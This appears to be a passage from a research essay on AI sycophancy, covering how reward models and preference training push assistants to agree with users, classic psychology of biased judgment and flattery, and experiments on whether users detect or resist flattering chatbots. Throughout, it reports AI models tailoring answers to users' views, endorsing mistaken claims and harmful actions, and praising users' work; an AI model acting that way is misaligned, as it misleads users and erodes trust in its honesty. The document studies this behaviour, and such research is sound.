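Raters can teach a model to tailor its answers even if they share no political views, as long as they prefer agreement with whoever is asking. Shapira and colleagues point out that this preference can favour opposite sides of an issue for different users, so collecting comparisons from both sides doesn't cancel it out.

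Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time, whether the user is a tenant or a landlord. The usual reward model then scores the agreeing answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. If the starting model argues for rent control half the time, training at *β* = 5 multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The trained model then argues for rent control with 88% of tenants and against it with 88% of landlords, so it shows no political lean when averaged over equal numbers of both.

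*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities, as Shapira and colleagues report. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may find an agreeing answer more supportive without sharing the belief, or may share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, but they have not tested this.

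Reward models score agreement above correction on some questions, but not on all. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the wrong answer rose on those questions and fell on the others. This kind of optimisation can therefore make a model more sycophantic or more truthful, depending on the question.

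Reward models make these errors even on questions they can get right. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, using only questions that each model got right when no user had suggested anything. After the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers tried to remove the signal for agreement from the models' internal calculations, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without causing other problems, such as less agreement with right ones.

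Bhattacharjee and colleagues put less blame on human raters, who often favoured agreement when it was warranted. When a user's factual claim was correct, for example, raters in two of the study's three collections chose the more agreeable answer about 14 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Those raters made no mistake, but a model trained on their choices could still learn to favour agreement in general.

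A second source of pressure is the automated judge, a language model that some developers use in place of human raters. It follows written criteria, which can reward agreement without anyone intending it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

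They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on criteria for 20 such values. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers when the criteria favoured the value, 36.9% when they favoured its opposite and 37.9% when they were neutral. These differences are small, and the researchers had selected values likely to produce them. Values chosen at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment shows that badly written criteria can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

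These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Shapira and colleagues' condition applies to one question at a time, so a collection with a weak average preference for agreement can still reward it strongly on certain questions. Criteria that reward agreement also affect training in much the same way as raters who like it. Both teams measured how training affects agreement with claims users make openly, but neither tested whether it makes a model respond more to a label or a memory profile. That kind of tailoring probably also depends on what models learn from ordinary text about different groups' views, and on instructions to personalise.

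This makes tailoring harder to remove. Shapira and colleagues prove that subtracting the right penalty from the scores of agreeing answers stops training from increasing agreement with mistaken users. In the earlier example, where raters favoured a mistaken user 60% of the time, the penalty would be 0.41 points. But to apply it, the developer needs a program that can detect both the user's mistake and the model's agreement with it. Shapira and colleagues note that such a program works less well when an answer conveys a view only through its selection and framing of material. An assistant would tailor a policy explanation to the tenant in this way.

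### Newer models and the limits of the premise

None of the experiments with labels and memory included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, the flagship models of late 2026. Results for slightly older models vary too much to predict how the flagships would behave. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly responded to a profile in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change in Jain and colleagues' tests. Yet Kimi K2.5, which also came out in 2026, changed its answers most in response to labels.

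Developers report some of their own results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but reports slightly more responses that are too discouraging or moralising. Despite that improvement, Sonnet 5 readily adopted users' suggestions in the tests by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad described earlier.

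Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model is slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. But a model can be even-handed across many prompts and still tailor its answers to each user. The model in the rent-control example is perfectly even-handed on average, yet it gives most tenants and most landlords the answers they want to hear.

The premise is therefore too strong as a claim about all assistants. If the tenant asks a neutral question from a new account, the assistant has nothing to tailor its answer to. The premise is well supported for many models that have a cue, and best supported for political questions, where every model that Fu and colleagues tested moved towards the label. For mistaken claims, the effect of a profile ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points. The evidence is thinnest for the case most important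 to the argument, where an assistant infers a user's views from memory and she never finds out.

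## Why agreement reads as accuracy

The third premise of the invisibility argument is that people judge an assistant's answers by the same views that shaped those answers, so they have no independent standard that might keep a tailored answer from winning them over. Psychologists tested the general idea long before today's AI assistants existed, in research on the death penalty, television news and ordinary compliments.

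### Judging a study by its conclusion

The best-known experiment comes from *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers picked 48 Stanford students with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study tracked murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, but the researchers varied which method went with which conclusion so that neither side always had the better one. After reading about the methods and some critics' objections, the students rated how well each study had been done, from −8 to +8.

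Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people, whom they had tested online in 2014. The table shows the average ratings from both experiments.

| Readers | Study that found deterrence | Study that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.02 | 0.78 |
| Opponents, 2014 | −0.56 | 2.25 |

In both experiments, each side thought the study it agreed with was better research. People accept welcome evidence at face value and look for flaws in the rest, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation. The earlier formula, rating = quality + *b* × match, gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. If both sides add the same *b* for a welcome conclusion, *b* is half the distance between the two sides' gaps. On a scale that spans 16 points, that is (3.1 + 1.8)/2, or about 2.5 points, in 1979 and about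 3.0 points in 2014.

The bias seems to come from uneven scrutiny. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, produced more objections to them and then judged them weaker. Examining an unwelcome argument closely is reasonable, but people examine welcome ones less, so a user whose assistant always agrees with her may seldom read its answers critically.

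Lord and colleagues also concluded that the same mixed evidence drives opposed groups further apart. By the end, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points towards the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points away from it. This conclusion has not held up well. The students were estimating their own change of mind, and Guess and Coppock report that no replication that measured attitudes before and after the reading found polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) did find polarization on capital punishment, but in people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, which separates people who become more extreme from neutral people who form an opinion, found that people do become more extreme, but infrequently.

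The original experiment also had no control group, because every student read the same mixture. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against the death penalty, both supporters and opponents shifted their views toward the side the evidence favored. A person can therefore rate a study as poor and still learn something from it.

That is good news for users, because unwelcome facts can still change their minds if the assistant supplies them. It is less reassuring for developers who train reward models on ratings, because people rate research higher when they agree with it, and that finding does replicate.

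### Why fair coverage looks hostile

Although people can find support for their views in mixed evidence, they often complain that balanced news is biased against them. Vallone, Ross and Lepper studied this in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), using news coverage of the 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. Christian militiamen had entered the camps after the Israeli army moved into west Beirut, and people disagreed bitterly about how much blame Israel deserved.

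The researchers showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news. The students rated its treatment of Israel from 1 (biased against) to 9 (biased in favour), with 5 meaning fair. The average rating was 2.9 among the 68 pro-Israeli students, 6.7 among the 27 pro-Arab students, and 3.8 among students with neutral or mixed feelings.

Vallone and colleagues found two reasons for the disagreement. First, the two sides applied different standards of fairness. Someone who has spent years accepting the evidence for one side and criticising the rest will think most of the good evidence favours that side, so an evenly divided report will seem to misrepresent the evidence. Second, the two sides perceived or remembered the coverage differently. Pro-Arab students said 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, whereas pro-Israeli students put the figures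 at 16% and 57%. After the researchers allowed for these differences, the two sides still disagreed about how biased the coverage was.

To look fair to one side, coverage would presumably have had to lean towards that side, although the experiment did not test this. An assistant that leaned towards each user could then seem fair to all of them, which would fit the earlier finding that people see chatbots as unbiased when the chatbots agree with them. An even-handed assistant could get complaints from both sides. Partisans would be useful testers because they notice slants against them, but a developer could not assume that every complaint was justified.

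In both partisan groups, students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their side, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.41. They may have known of more facts that the programmes had left out. These students also cared more about the conflict, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of caring. Still, a developer can't assume that well-informed raters will be impartial.

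One criticism is that nobody had an objective measure of the coverage. The neutral students' average was closer to the pro-Israeli average, so the pro-Israeli complaint may have been partly right. But the better-informed neutral students fell about midway between the two sides, and the sides can't both have been right about the direction of the bias.

People also seem to need strong feelings about an issue to see hostile bias. In a telephone survey of 160 voters before the 1980 US presidential election, 66% said the media had been fair, although 89% of those who saw a bias thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, Vallone and colleagues showed people articles about the candidates and found no general tendency to see hostile bias, and few participants still cared much. Dozens of later experiments and surveys have found the effect on other issues. The evidence for premise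 3 is therefore good for questions that people feel strongly about, but it has little bearing on the routine requests that make up much of what people ask a chatbot.

### Looking inward for bias

People know that others are biased but mostly don't apply the lesson to themselves, as Pronin, Lin and Ross found in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). The researchers described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students, calling them "tendencies" to avoid giving offence. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75. In another class, 30 students rated themselves at 5.05 and their classmates at 5.85.

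In another study, Pronin and colleagues had 91 students compare themselves with other students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that they would score lower on a more objective measure. Most said that their ratings were accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of those who denied any bias were presumably right, since many people are more dependable than average, but probably not all of them were.

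Pronin and colleagues also gave pairs of strangers a fake test of social intelligence, then told one member of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the person with the good score thought more highly of the test than their partner did. The researchers then explained that people tend to favour tests on which they do well, and asked how much each person's score had influenced their opinion of the test. On a seven-point scale, participants in those 15 pairs rated the influence on their partner at 4.30 and on themselves at 3.57.

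Nearly all of this gap came from the people who had received good news. They rated the influence on themselves at 3.67 and on their unsuccessful partners at 5.00. Those who had received bad news gave 3.40 for themselves and 3.60 for their partners. Approving of a test after passing it doesn't look biased the way rejecting one after failing it does, apparently even to someone who failed. This result is tentative because there were only 15 people on each side, but those who had received good news were in a similar position to a user who has just read a pleasing answer.

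Pronin and colleagues attribute the blind spot partly to how people check themselves for bias. Suppose the tenant who supports rent control wonders whether she likes her assistant's answer only because it agrees with her. She searches her thoughts for a wish to be right but finds only reasons to like the answer, such as its clear explanation of the studies it cited. She concludes that she is being objective, but her bias may have determined which reasons came to mind without her noticing. The mistaken belief that looking inward reveals the causes of one's judgments is called the introspection illusion.

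People trust other people's introspection less than their own. In one experiment, participants recorded their thoughts as they considered whether bias had affected one of their answers. They concluded that it probably hadn't, but people who listened to the recordings weren't convinced. A second source of the blind spot, according to Pronin (2007), is people's conviction that they see reality directly. Anyone with this conviction will conclude that people who disagree with her must be biased. The same reasoning implies that an assistant that agrees with her must be accurate.

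Later researchers replicated the blind spot, and in one sample of more than 600 Americans, over 85% thought they were less biased than the average American. The explanation for the effect is less certain, because researchers haven't settled how reliable introspection is in everyday life. Timothy Wilson, one of the psychologists whose work in the 1970s inspired the explanation, later conceded that their early claims had gone too far. People do know some things about their own reasons that an observer can't know.

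The blind spot also has limits. Students did not claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination, stage fright or underestimating how long a task will take. People notice these failings when they happen or soon afterwards. Pronin and colleagues also found that 76 travellers at San Francisco airport showed a blind spot for biases that people seldom become aware of, but not for those they usually discover. The hidden biases were mostly the more embarrassing ones, so vanity may explain part of the difference. Still, the pattern suggests that people could learn to admit a weakness for flattery if its effects were easier to see.

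### Flattery as its target and an onlooker see it

If people miss flattery because they want to be right, onlookers should notice it sooner than the person being flattered. Psychologists have tested this in research on ingratiation, which means acting in order to be liked. Roos Vonk, who studied the subject experimentally, writes in *Ingratiation* that onlookers tend to notice it quickly, while its targets are less suspicious. When an employee flatters his boss, his colleagues can see what he stands to gain. The boss wants to believe the compliments are sincere, and the employee may half believe them too, so neither has much reason to look closely.

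In *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon (1996) combined the results of earlier studies and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people judged someone's performance and a larger one on how much they liked the person. The effects depended on how transparent the attempt was and on whether the person judging was its target or an onlooker. Research on job interviews shows that a candidate's efforts to make a good impression raise ratings more when the interviewer gives them than when an onlooker does.

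But onlookers don't always object to flattery. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti had Italian students read a speech by an invented politician. Some versions praised the audience. The praise improved the politician's image among both students in the praised group and those outside it. It didn't make the onlookers more suspicious, perhaps because they took it as a sign of kindness. In the first of the two experiments, the flattery was a single sentence about how much the candidate valued a department's students, which could easily have been true.

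When onlookers do react badly to flattery, they aren't necessarily judging the praise more accurately. Chan and Sengupta argue in *Observing flattery* that onlookers spontaneously compare themselves with the person being flattered. A novelist who watches an assistant praise a rival's manuscript may object out of envy, and would object just as much if the manuscript were good.

People sometimes recognise flattery and enjoy it anyway. In *Sincere praise and flattery*, participants could tell flattery from sincere praise and considered it less reliable. Compared with no praise, flattery still made them happier and made them like the on-screen face that delivered it more. *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, a summary from the American Marketing Association, describes research in which people consciously discounted a flattering message but kept a favourable gut feeling towards its source.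 That feeling influenced what followed more than their considered opinion did.

This research best supports the premise for open praise, the easiest kind of flattery to notice. Onlookers have an advantage mainly when they can see a motive. A chatbot has no boss to please or promotion to win, so even onlookers may not see the kind of motive that gives a human flatterer away.

### Agreement as a sign of competence

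Even a rational person who wants only the truth should put more trust in a source that agrees with her, as long as she has some reason for her beliefs, so vanity and careless reading may not be the whole explanation. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias And Reputation*, built a model of the news business on this idea. Readers can't directly observe how accurate a newspaper is, so they judge it partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy then has an incentive to slant its reports towards its readers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off.

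Suppose the tenant is 80% sure that a certain rent law reduced evictions. She doesn't know whether her assistant is competent, in which case it is right 90% of the time on such questions, or incompetent, in which case it is right 50% of the time. She considers the two equally likely. A competent assistant will agree with her if they are both right or both wrong:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

An incompetent assistant will agree with her half the time. If the assistant agrees, the probability that it is competent rises from 0.50 to 0.74/(0.74 + 0.50), or about 0.60. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 0.26/(0.26 + 0.50), or about 0.34. Disagreement lowers trust in the assistant more than agreement raises it, and one of each would leave the probability at about 0.43, below where it started.

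The tenant has made no error and doesn't want flattery. But if she rates the answer by how competent the assistant seems, she will rate agreement higher, and so will every other rational rater with a view on the question. Training on their ratings would reward tailored flattery. Choosing less vain raters wouldn't solve this, but giving raters independent evidence about the right answer would help. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, bias also falls when readers get such evidence and when independently owned outlets compete.

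A similar defence applies to some of the older experiments. A student with good reason to think the death penalty deters murder also has reason to suspect a flaw in a study that found otherwise. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue that even polarization is consistent with evaluating evidence without bias. The defence is less convincing for the fake test of social intelligence, where people thought better of the test if they had done well on it, and then saw more bias in their partners than in themselves. It doesn't apply to pure matters of taste, such as the tenant's love of free verse, because an assistant that agrees about them is neither right nor wrong.

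Both explanations are probably true of most people. They are hard to tell apart from ratings alone, because both predict higher ratings for agreement. Their predictions differ when someone has no opinion on a question. If she is only 50% confident in her guess, a competent assistant and an incompetent one are equally likely to agree with it, so agreement should not affect her trust if she is rational.

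### When agreement becomes suspicious

The same arithmetic shows how a user could catch a flatterer. An honest, competent assistant should sometimes disagree with the tenant, because both she and the assistant are sometimes wrong. If she asks ten questions and is 80% sure of her view on each, the assistant has a 0.74 chance of agreeing with her on any one question. The chance that it agrees on all ten is 0.74¹⁰, or about 0.05, whereas a flatterer that always agrees would do so on all ten.

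Suppose a user starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the assistant is a flatterer and a 90% chance that it is honest and competent. After it agrees with her ten times in a row, the chance that it is a flatterer rises to about 69%. But if she never considers flattery and is only deciding whether the assistant is competent or incompetent, the same ten agreements that should have made her suspicious make her 98% sure that it is competent.

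The warning is weaker for someone with stronger opinions. If she is 99% sure of each view, she would expect an honest, competent assistant to agree with her 89.2% of the time, and the probability of ten agreements in a row would be about 0.32. Ten agreements would raise her suspicion of flattery from 10% to only 26%. She would need about 26 agreements in a row to get as strong a warning as the less certain user gets from ten.

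Her judgment of the assistant depends on how sure she feels rather than how often she is right. If she is wrong about a fifth of these questions, an honest assistant would contradict her fairly often, but she still won't find it odd that hers never does. With the starting odds of the earlier example, a single disagreement would also cut her trust in an honest assistant from 0.50 to about 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the user who is 80% sure.

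These figures assume that the ten questions are independent, meaning that being right about one makes her no more likely to be right about the next, and that the assistant's mistakes are independent too. Political opinions often aren't independent, because they rest on a shared view of the world. In the extreme case, the tenant's ten opinions are all true or all false together, with an 80% chance that they are true. An honest assistant whose mistakes were still independent would then have about a 28% chance of agreeing with all ten, instead of 5%. She may therefore learn little more from ten questions about rent control, taxes and welfare than from a few. She would get a better test from unrelated questions on which she has a definite view but could easily be wrong.

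## What users notice, and whether noticing protects them

Users could in principle detect flattery by counting how often their assistant agrees with them, but few do. Experiments are therefore a better guide to what users notice in ordinary conversations. Some also show what happens to people's opinions once someone has pointed out the flattery.

Detecting flattery is different from resisting it. A user detects flattery if she recognises that an answer is slanted in her favour, and resists it if she ends up with the opinion she would have formed from an unslanted answer. If detection reliably led to resistance, developers could protect users by warning them.

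### Higher ratings and firmer convictions

Cheng and colleagues published the final version of their study in *Science* in March 2026, adding a third experiment that brought the total to 2,405 participants. In two of the experiments, people imagined being the person at fault in a conflict taken from Reddit and read one reply about it. In the other, they discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how many points higher or lower people's answers were after flattering replies than after critical ones, on seven- or eight-point scales.

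| Measure | Imagined conflict, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
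| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The replies that participants rated higher also left them more sure of themselves and less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

The article also reports that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure is based on differences in percentage points, not a relative increase. On open questions about personal problems, human advisers endorsed the asker's action in 39% of cases and the models did so in about 87%, a difference of 48 points. A relative increase of 48% would have put the models at only 58%. On Reddit posts where readers had blamed the author, the human rate was zero by definition and the models' rate was 51%.

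The overall 49% is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47. The 47 is the percentage of harmful actions that the models endorsed in another test, for which the article gives no human rate. The rates for the open questions and the harmful actions exclude answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected what the user had done, which left only 885 of the 3,027 open questions for the typical model. When the models took a clear position, they flattered people far more than human advisers did, but they often didn't take one.

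People's impressions of objectivity reveal flattery no better than their ratings of quality do. The earlier results from Cheng and colleagues and from Rathje and colleagues, whose experiments included 3,285 people, both suggest this. In the *Science* experiment with 801 people, flattery had a larger effect on those who considered the adviser more objective. Making an assistant seem less objective might weaken its influence, but the researchers measured perceived objectivity without controlling it, so people may have called a reply objective because it had already convinced them.

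### When flattery gets noticed

Users notice flattery more readily when it comes as compliments than when it comes as agreement. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people chat about self-driving cars with an assistant that either adapted to the user's opinion or kept to a balanced view. Its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Adapting to the user's opinion made the assistant seem less authentic and lowered trust when it complimented users, but had the opposite effects when its tone was neutral.

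Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal at face value but wonder about the speaker's motives when they notice several at once. If so, a developer who removed the compliments but kept the agreement could make flattery harder to notice. The experiment covered only one topic, and few people have as much at stake in it as in a quarrel with a friend.

People can miss quiet agreement even when it harms them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with little experience of machine learning to repair two programs, each with four planted errors. The students used a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots gave similar help when a student's ideas were sound, but when a student had a mistaken idea about what was wrong, one chatbot endorsed it and the other corrected it.

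Students relied on unhelpful advice for 47% of their work with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% with the corrective one, and their programs performed significantly worse. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. In interviews, 12 students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots, five had noticed something other than flattery, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations, and only seven described a difference related to flattery.

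Some students who noticed a difference blamed themselves for it. One thought the agreeable chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student hadn't asked open-ended questions. This was a reasonable guess, since the students used the two chatbots on different programs and never saw how both would answer the same question.

Participants noticed some of the difference. In the survey, they rated the corrective chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and for how much their work had improved. They could tell that one session had gone better, but they didn't connect this to the chatbot's tendency to agree with them.

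At least two of the seven students who recognised the flattery had also relied on the agreeable chatbot's bad advice. One of them explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". These students described the flattery after finishing both tasks, so they may have recognised it too late. But the remark also suggests that a beginner who suspects the chatbot is merely agreeing with her may follow it anyway if she has no better idea of her own.

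Outsiders seem to spot a chatbot's flattery more easily than the person being flattered, as they do with human flatterers. According to a news summary of Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026), outside annotators flagged flattery that users had missed in their own chats. This fits premise 3 of the invisibility argument, since the annotators had less reason to want the answers to be true.

### Large differences that ratings hardly register

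Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether users respond to differences in sycophancy that are easy to measure in a model. They used instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the objective version to put accuracy before agreement, gave the ordinary version no special instructions, and made the other two sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

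The researchers first tested the versions without human participants. In one test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. In another, the model judged the same conflict from each party's side. Then 200 people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The last two columns of the table come from these discussions.

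| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Conflicts in which it cleared both parties | Discussions that changed the person's opinion | Discussions that lowered the person's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 24.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

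On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Their ratings of the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from their ratings of the ordinary one. A developer who saw only these ratings could not have told that the strongly sycophantic version gave up correct answers so easily.

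This fits the claim that people don't see a bias in their own answers, because each participant used only one version. But nobody asked participants whether the assistant was flattering them, so some may have noticed and not minded. They may also have rated the objective version lower because of its manner, since the instructions affected how it disagreed as well as how often. The factual tests were separate from the policy discussions, so the ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers.

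### Warned and still persuaded

Failing to notice flattery doesn't seem to be the only reason it influences people, because warning them about it gave only limited protection when Ibrahim and colleagues tested three banners above a sycophantic chatbot. The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, but did not clearly make them less sure that they were in the right in a conflict, and had no detectable effect on their willingness to repair it. The third banner, which said only that the chatbot was an AI and not a human, had no detectable effect on any measured outcome.

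Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI without reducing its influence. But by the standard they set in advance, they could rule out a meaningful benefit only for the longer warning's effect on willingness to repair.

The warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, hardly more than it lowered people's belief that they were right. Since it barely changed what people thought of the chatbot, it couldn't be expected to change much else.

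A demonstration seems to affect perception more than a banner does. In one experiment by Ye, Kraut and Rathje, users first watched the AI validate both sides of a conflict. According to the same news summary, perceived objectivity fell by 0.23 standard deviations and persuasion by only 0.04 in results pooled over 3,982 people. Perceived objectivity therefore fell about six times as much as persuasion, which is better evidence that users can detect flattery without resisting it.

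Cheng and colleagues' experiment with 801 people produced a larger change in trust by telling some participants that a person had written the replies and others that an AI had, though the replies were identical. Those who believed that an AI was the author rated the author's integrity about 1.1 points lower on a scale from 0 to 7, and the reply's quality 0.64 points lower. Yet the flattering replies affected both groups' belief in being right and willingness to make amends about equally. This shows that people can be persuaded by a source they trust less. It doesn't show what happens when they know they are being flattered, because people can know that an AI wrote a reply without knowing that it is biased in their favour.

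A warned user might still be persuaded, partly because she remembers the assistant's arguments. If the tenant who supports rent control learns that her assistant tends to flatter its users, she can discount its opinion. But she still remembers the studies it described, and she can't tell from the warning which studies the assistant left out.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that flattery may work through feelings, such as the sense of being understood, while a warning appeals to deliberate judgment. Consistent with this, neither explicit warning changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt. In research on human flatterers, people could likewise discount a compliment and still feel warmly towards whoever gave it. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a warning might mistakenly convince people that they understand how the system works, and so make them more comfortable relying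 on it.

Noticing may still protect people by making them use the chatbot less. Both explicit warnings reduced people's stated likelihood of returning to it, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. The study didn't measure whether people actually used it less.

### Flattering advice that narrows disagreement

The experiments so far mostly compare flattery with criticism, or flattery with and without a warning. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared flattery with no advice. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30 they had adapted from earlier research. The decisions included forecasting a company's earnings, saving money for later and rating a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation.

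In one task, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount they sent would be doubled, but there was a 10% chance it would be lost. Each participant first said whether they were leaning towards sending a little or a lot. Some then chose an amount straight away. Others first talked for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

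The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the chatbot with the extra instruction. If people took these considerations at face value, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

Without a chat, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, both groups had moved, and the gap had narrowed to 0.81. After a chat with the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 1.00, which is not significantly different from the gap without a chat. The extra flattery therefore cancelled most of the narrowing, but it didn't push people further apart than they would have been without a chat.

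Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. The result doesn't depend on one unusual task. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the effect was at least marginally significant in only 10. It narrowed about as much in tasks with a moral side as in those without.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models of September 2026 such as Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but almost three quarters were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. The researchers found no significant trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

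Participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic chatbot either. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that difference could be due to chance. These differences are tiny, but if people always preferred more agreement, they would have favored the more sycophantic chatbot.

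This can be reconciled with the other studies. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a flattering assistant to a critical one, and their flattering assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. Naveed and Fain found that people preferred an ordinary assistant to an objective one, but didn't prefer extra sycophancy to the ordinary amount. Together, the results suggest that approval rises as an assistant becomes less critical, then levels off or falls slightly at around the current level of flattery. Training on overall approval may therefore add little open flattery, but it would also counteract attempts to remove what is already there.

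Other measurements suggest that ordinary assistants do limited harm to people's opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, though versions built to agree or disagree sometimes did have an effect. In Naveed and Fain's discussions, people were about equally likely to change their opinions whichever version they talked to. In a second study, 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, although the three more agreeable ones were much more likely to praise work that the user claimed to like.

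### How both sets of findings can be true

Advice slanted towards the user can still move her towards the middle, because it contains information as well as flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's answers to questions with a correct solution became 0.12 standard deviations more accurate after they talked to the ordinary chatbot. The gap between the two groups also narrowed more when the chatbot stated more objective facts.

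A simple formula shows how information and flattery combine:

final view = (1 − *w*) × own view + *w* × (what the assistant says − the flattery she expects)

The weight the user gives to the assistant is *w*. Suppose the tenant's support for rent control is +10 on a scale where 0 is neutral, and the landlord's is −10. The assistant's honest estimate is 0, but it adds some flattery toward the user's view. The tenant gives the assistant a weight of 0.2. The table shows her resulting support, and the landlord's results are the same with the sign reversed.

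| Flattery the assistant adds | Flattery the tenant expects | Tenant's final view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 9.2 |
| 16 | 6 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 0 | 11.2 |

If she expects exactly as much flattery as she gets, she subtracts it and ends up where an honest assistant would have taken her. Conlon and Schwardmann think something like this happened in their experiment. Their participants had encountered products like ChatGPT before and may have learned to discount what they said. The more sycophantic chatbot flattered them more than they were used to, as in the fourth row, and they ended up about where they had started.

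But the third row shows that people can move towards the middle without discounting the advice. A tenant who takes the assistant's +6 at face value still ends up at 9.2, because +6 is less extreme than her own +10. She would become more extreme only if the advice, after any discount, were more extreme than her own view. Conlon and Schwardmann's main result therefore doesn't prove that people saw through the flattery.

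A better test of discounting is whether experienced users do it more. People who used AI tools at least weekly moved closer together than those who used them less often. Among Bo and colleagues' 24 students, the agreeable chatbot also did less harm to the beliefs of frequent chatbot users, although they were no more likely to notice the flattery. If experience teaches people to discount agreement out of habit, they could resist flattery without being able to identify it.

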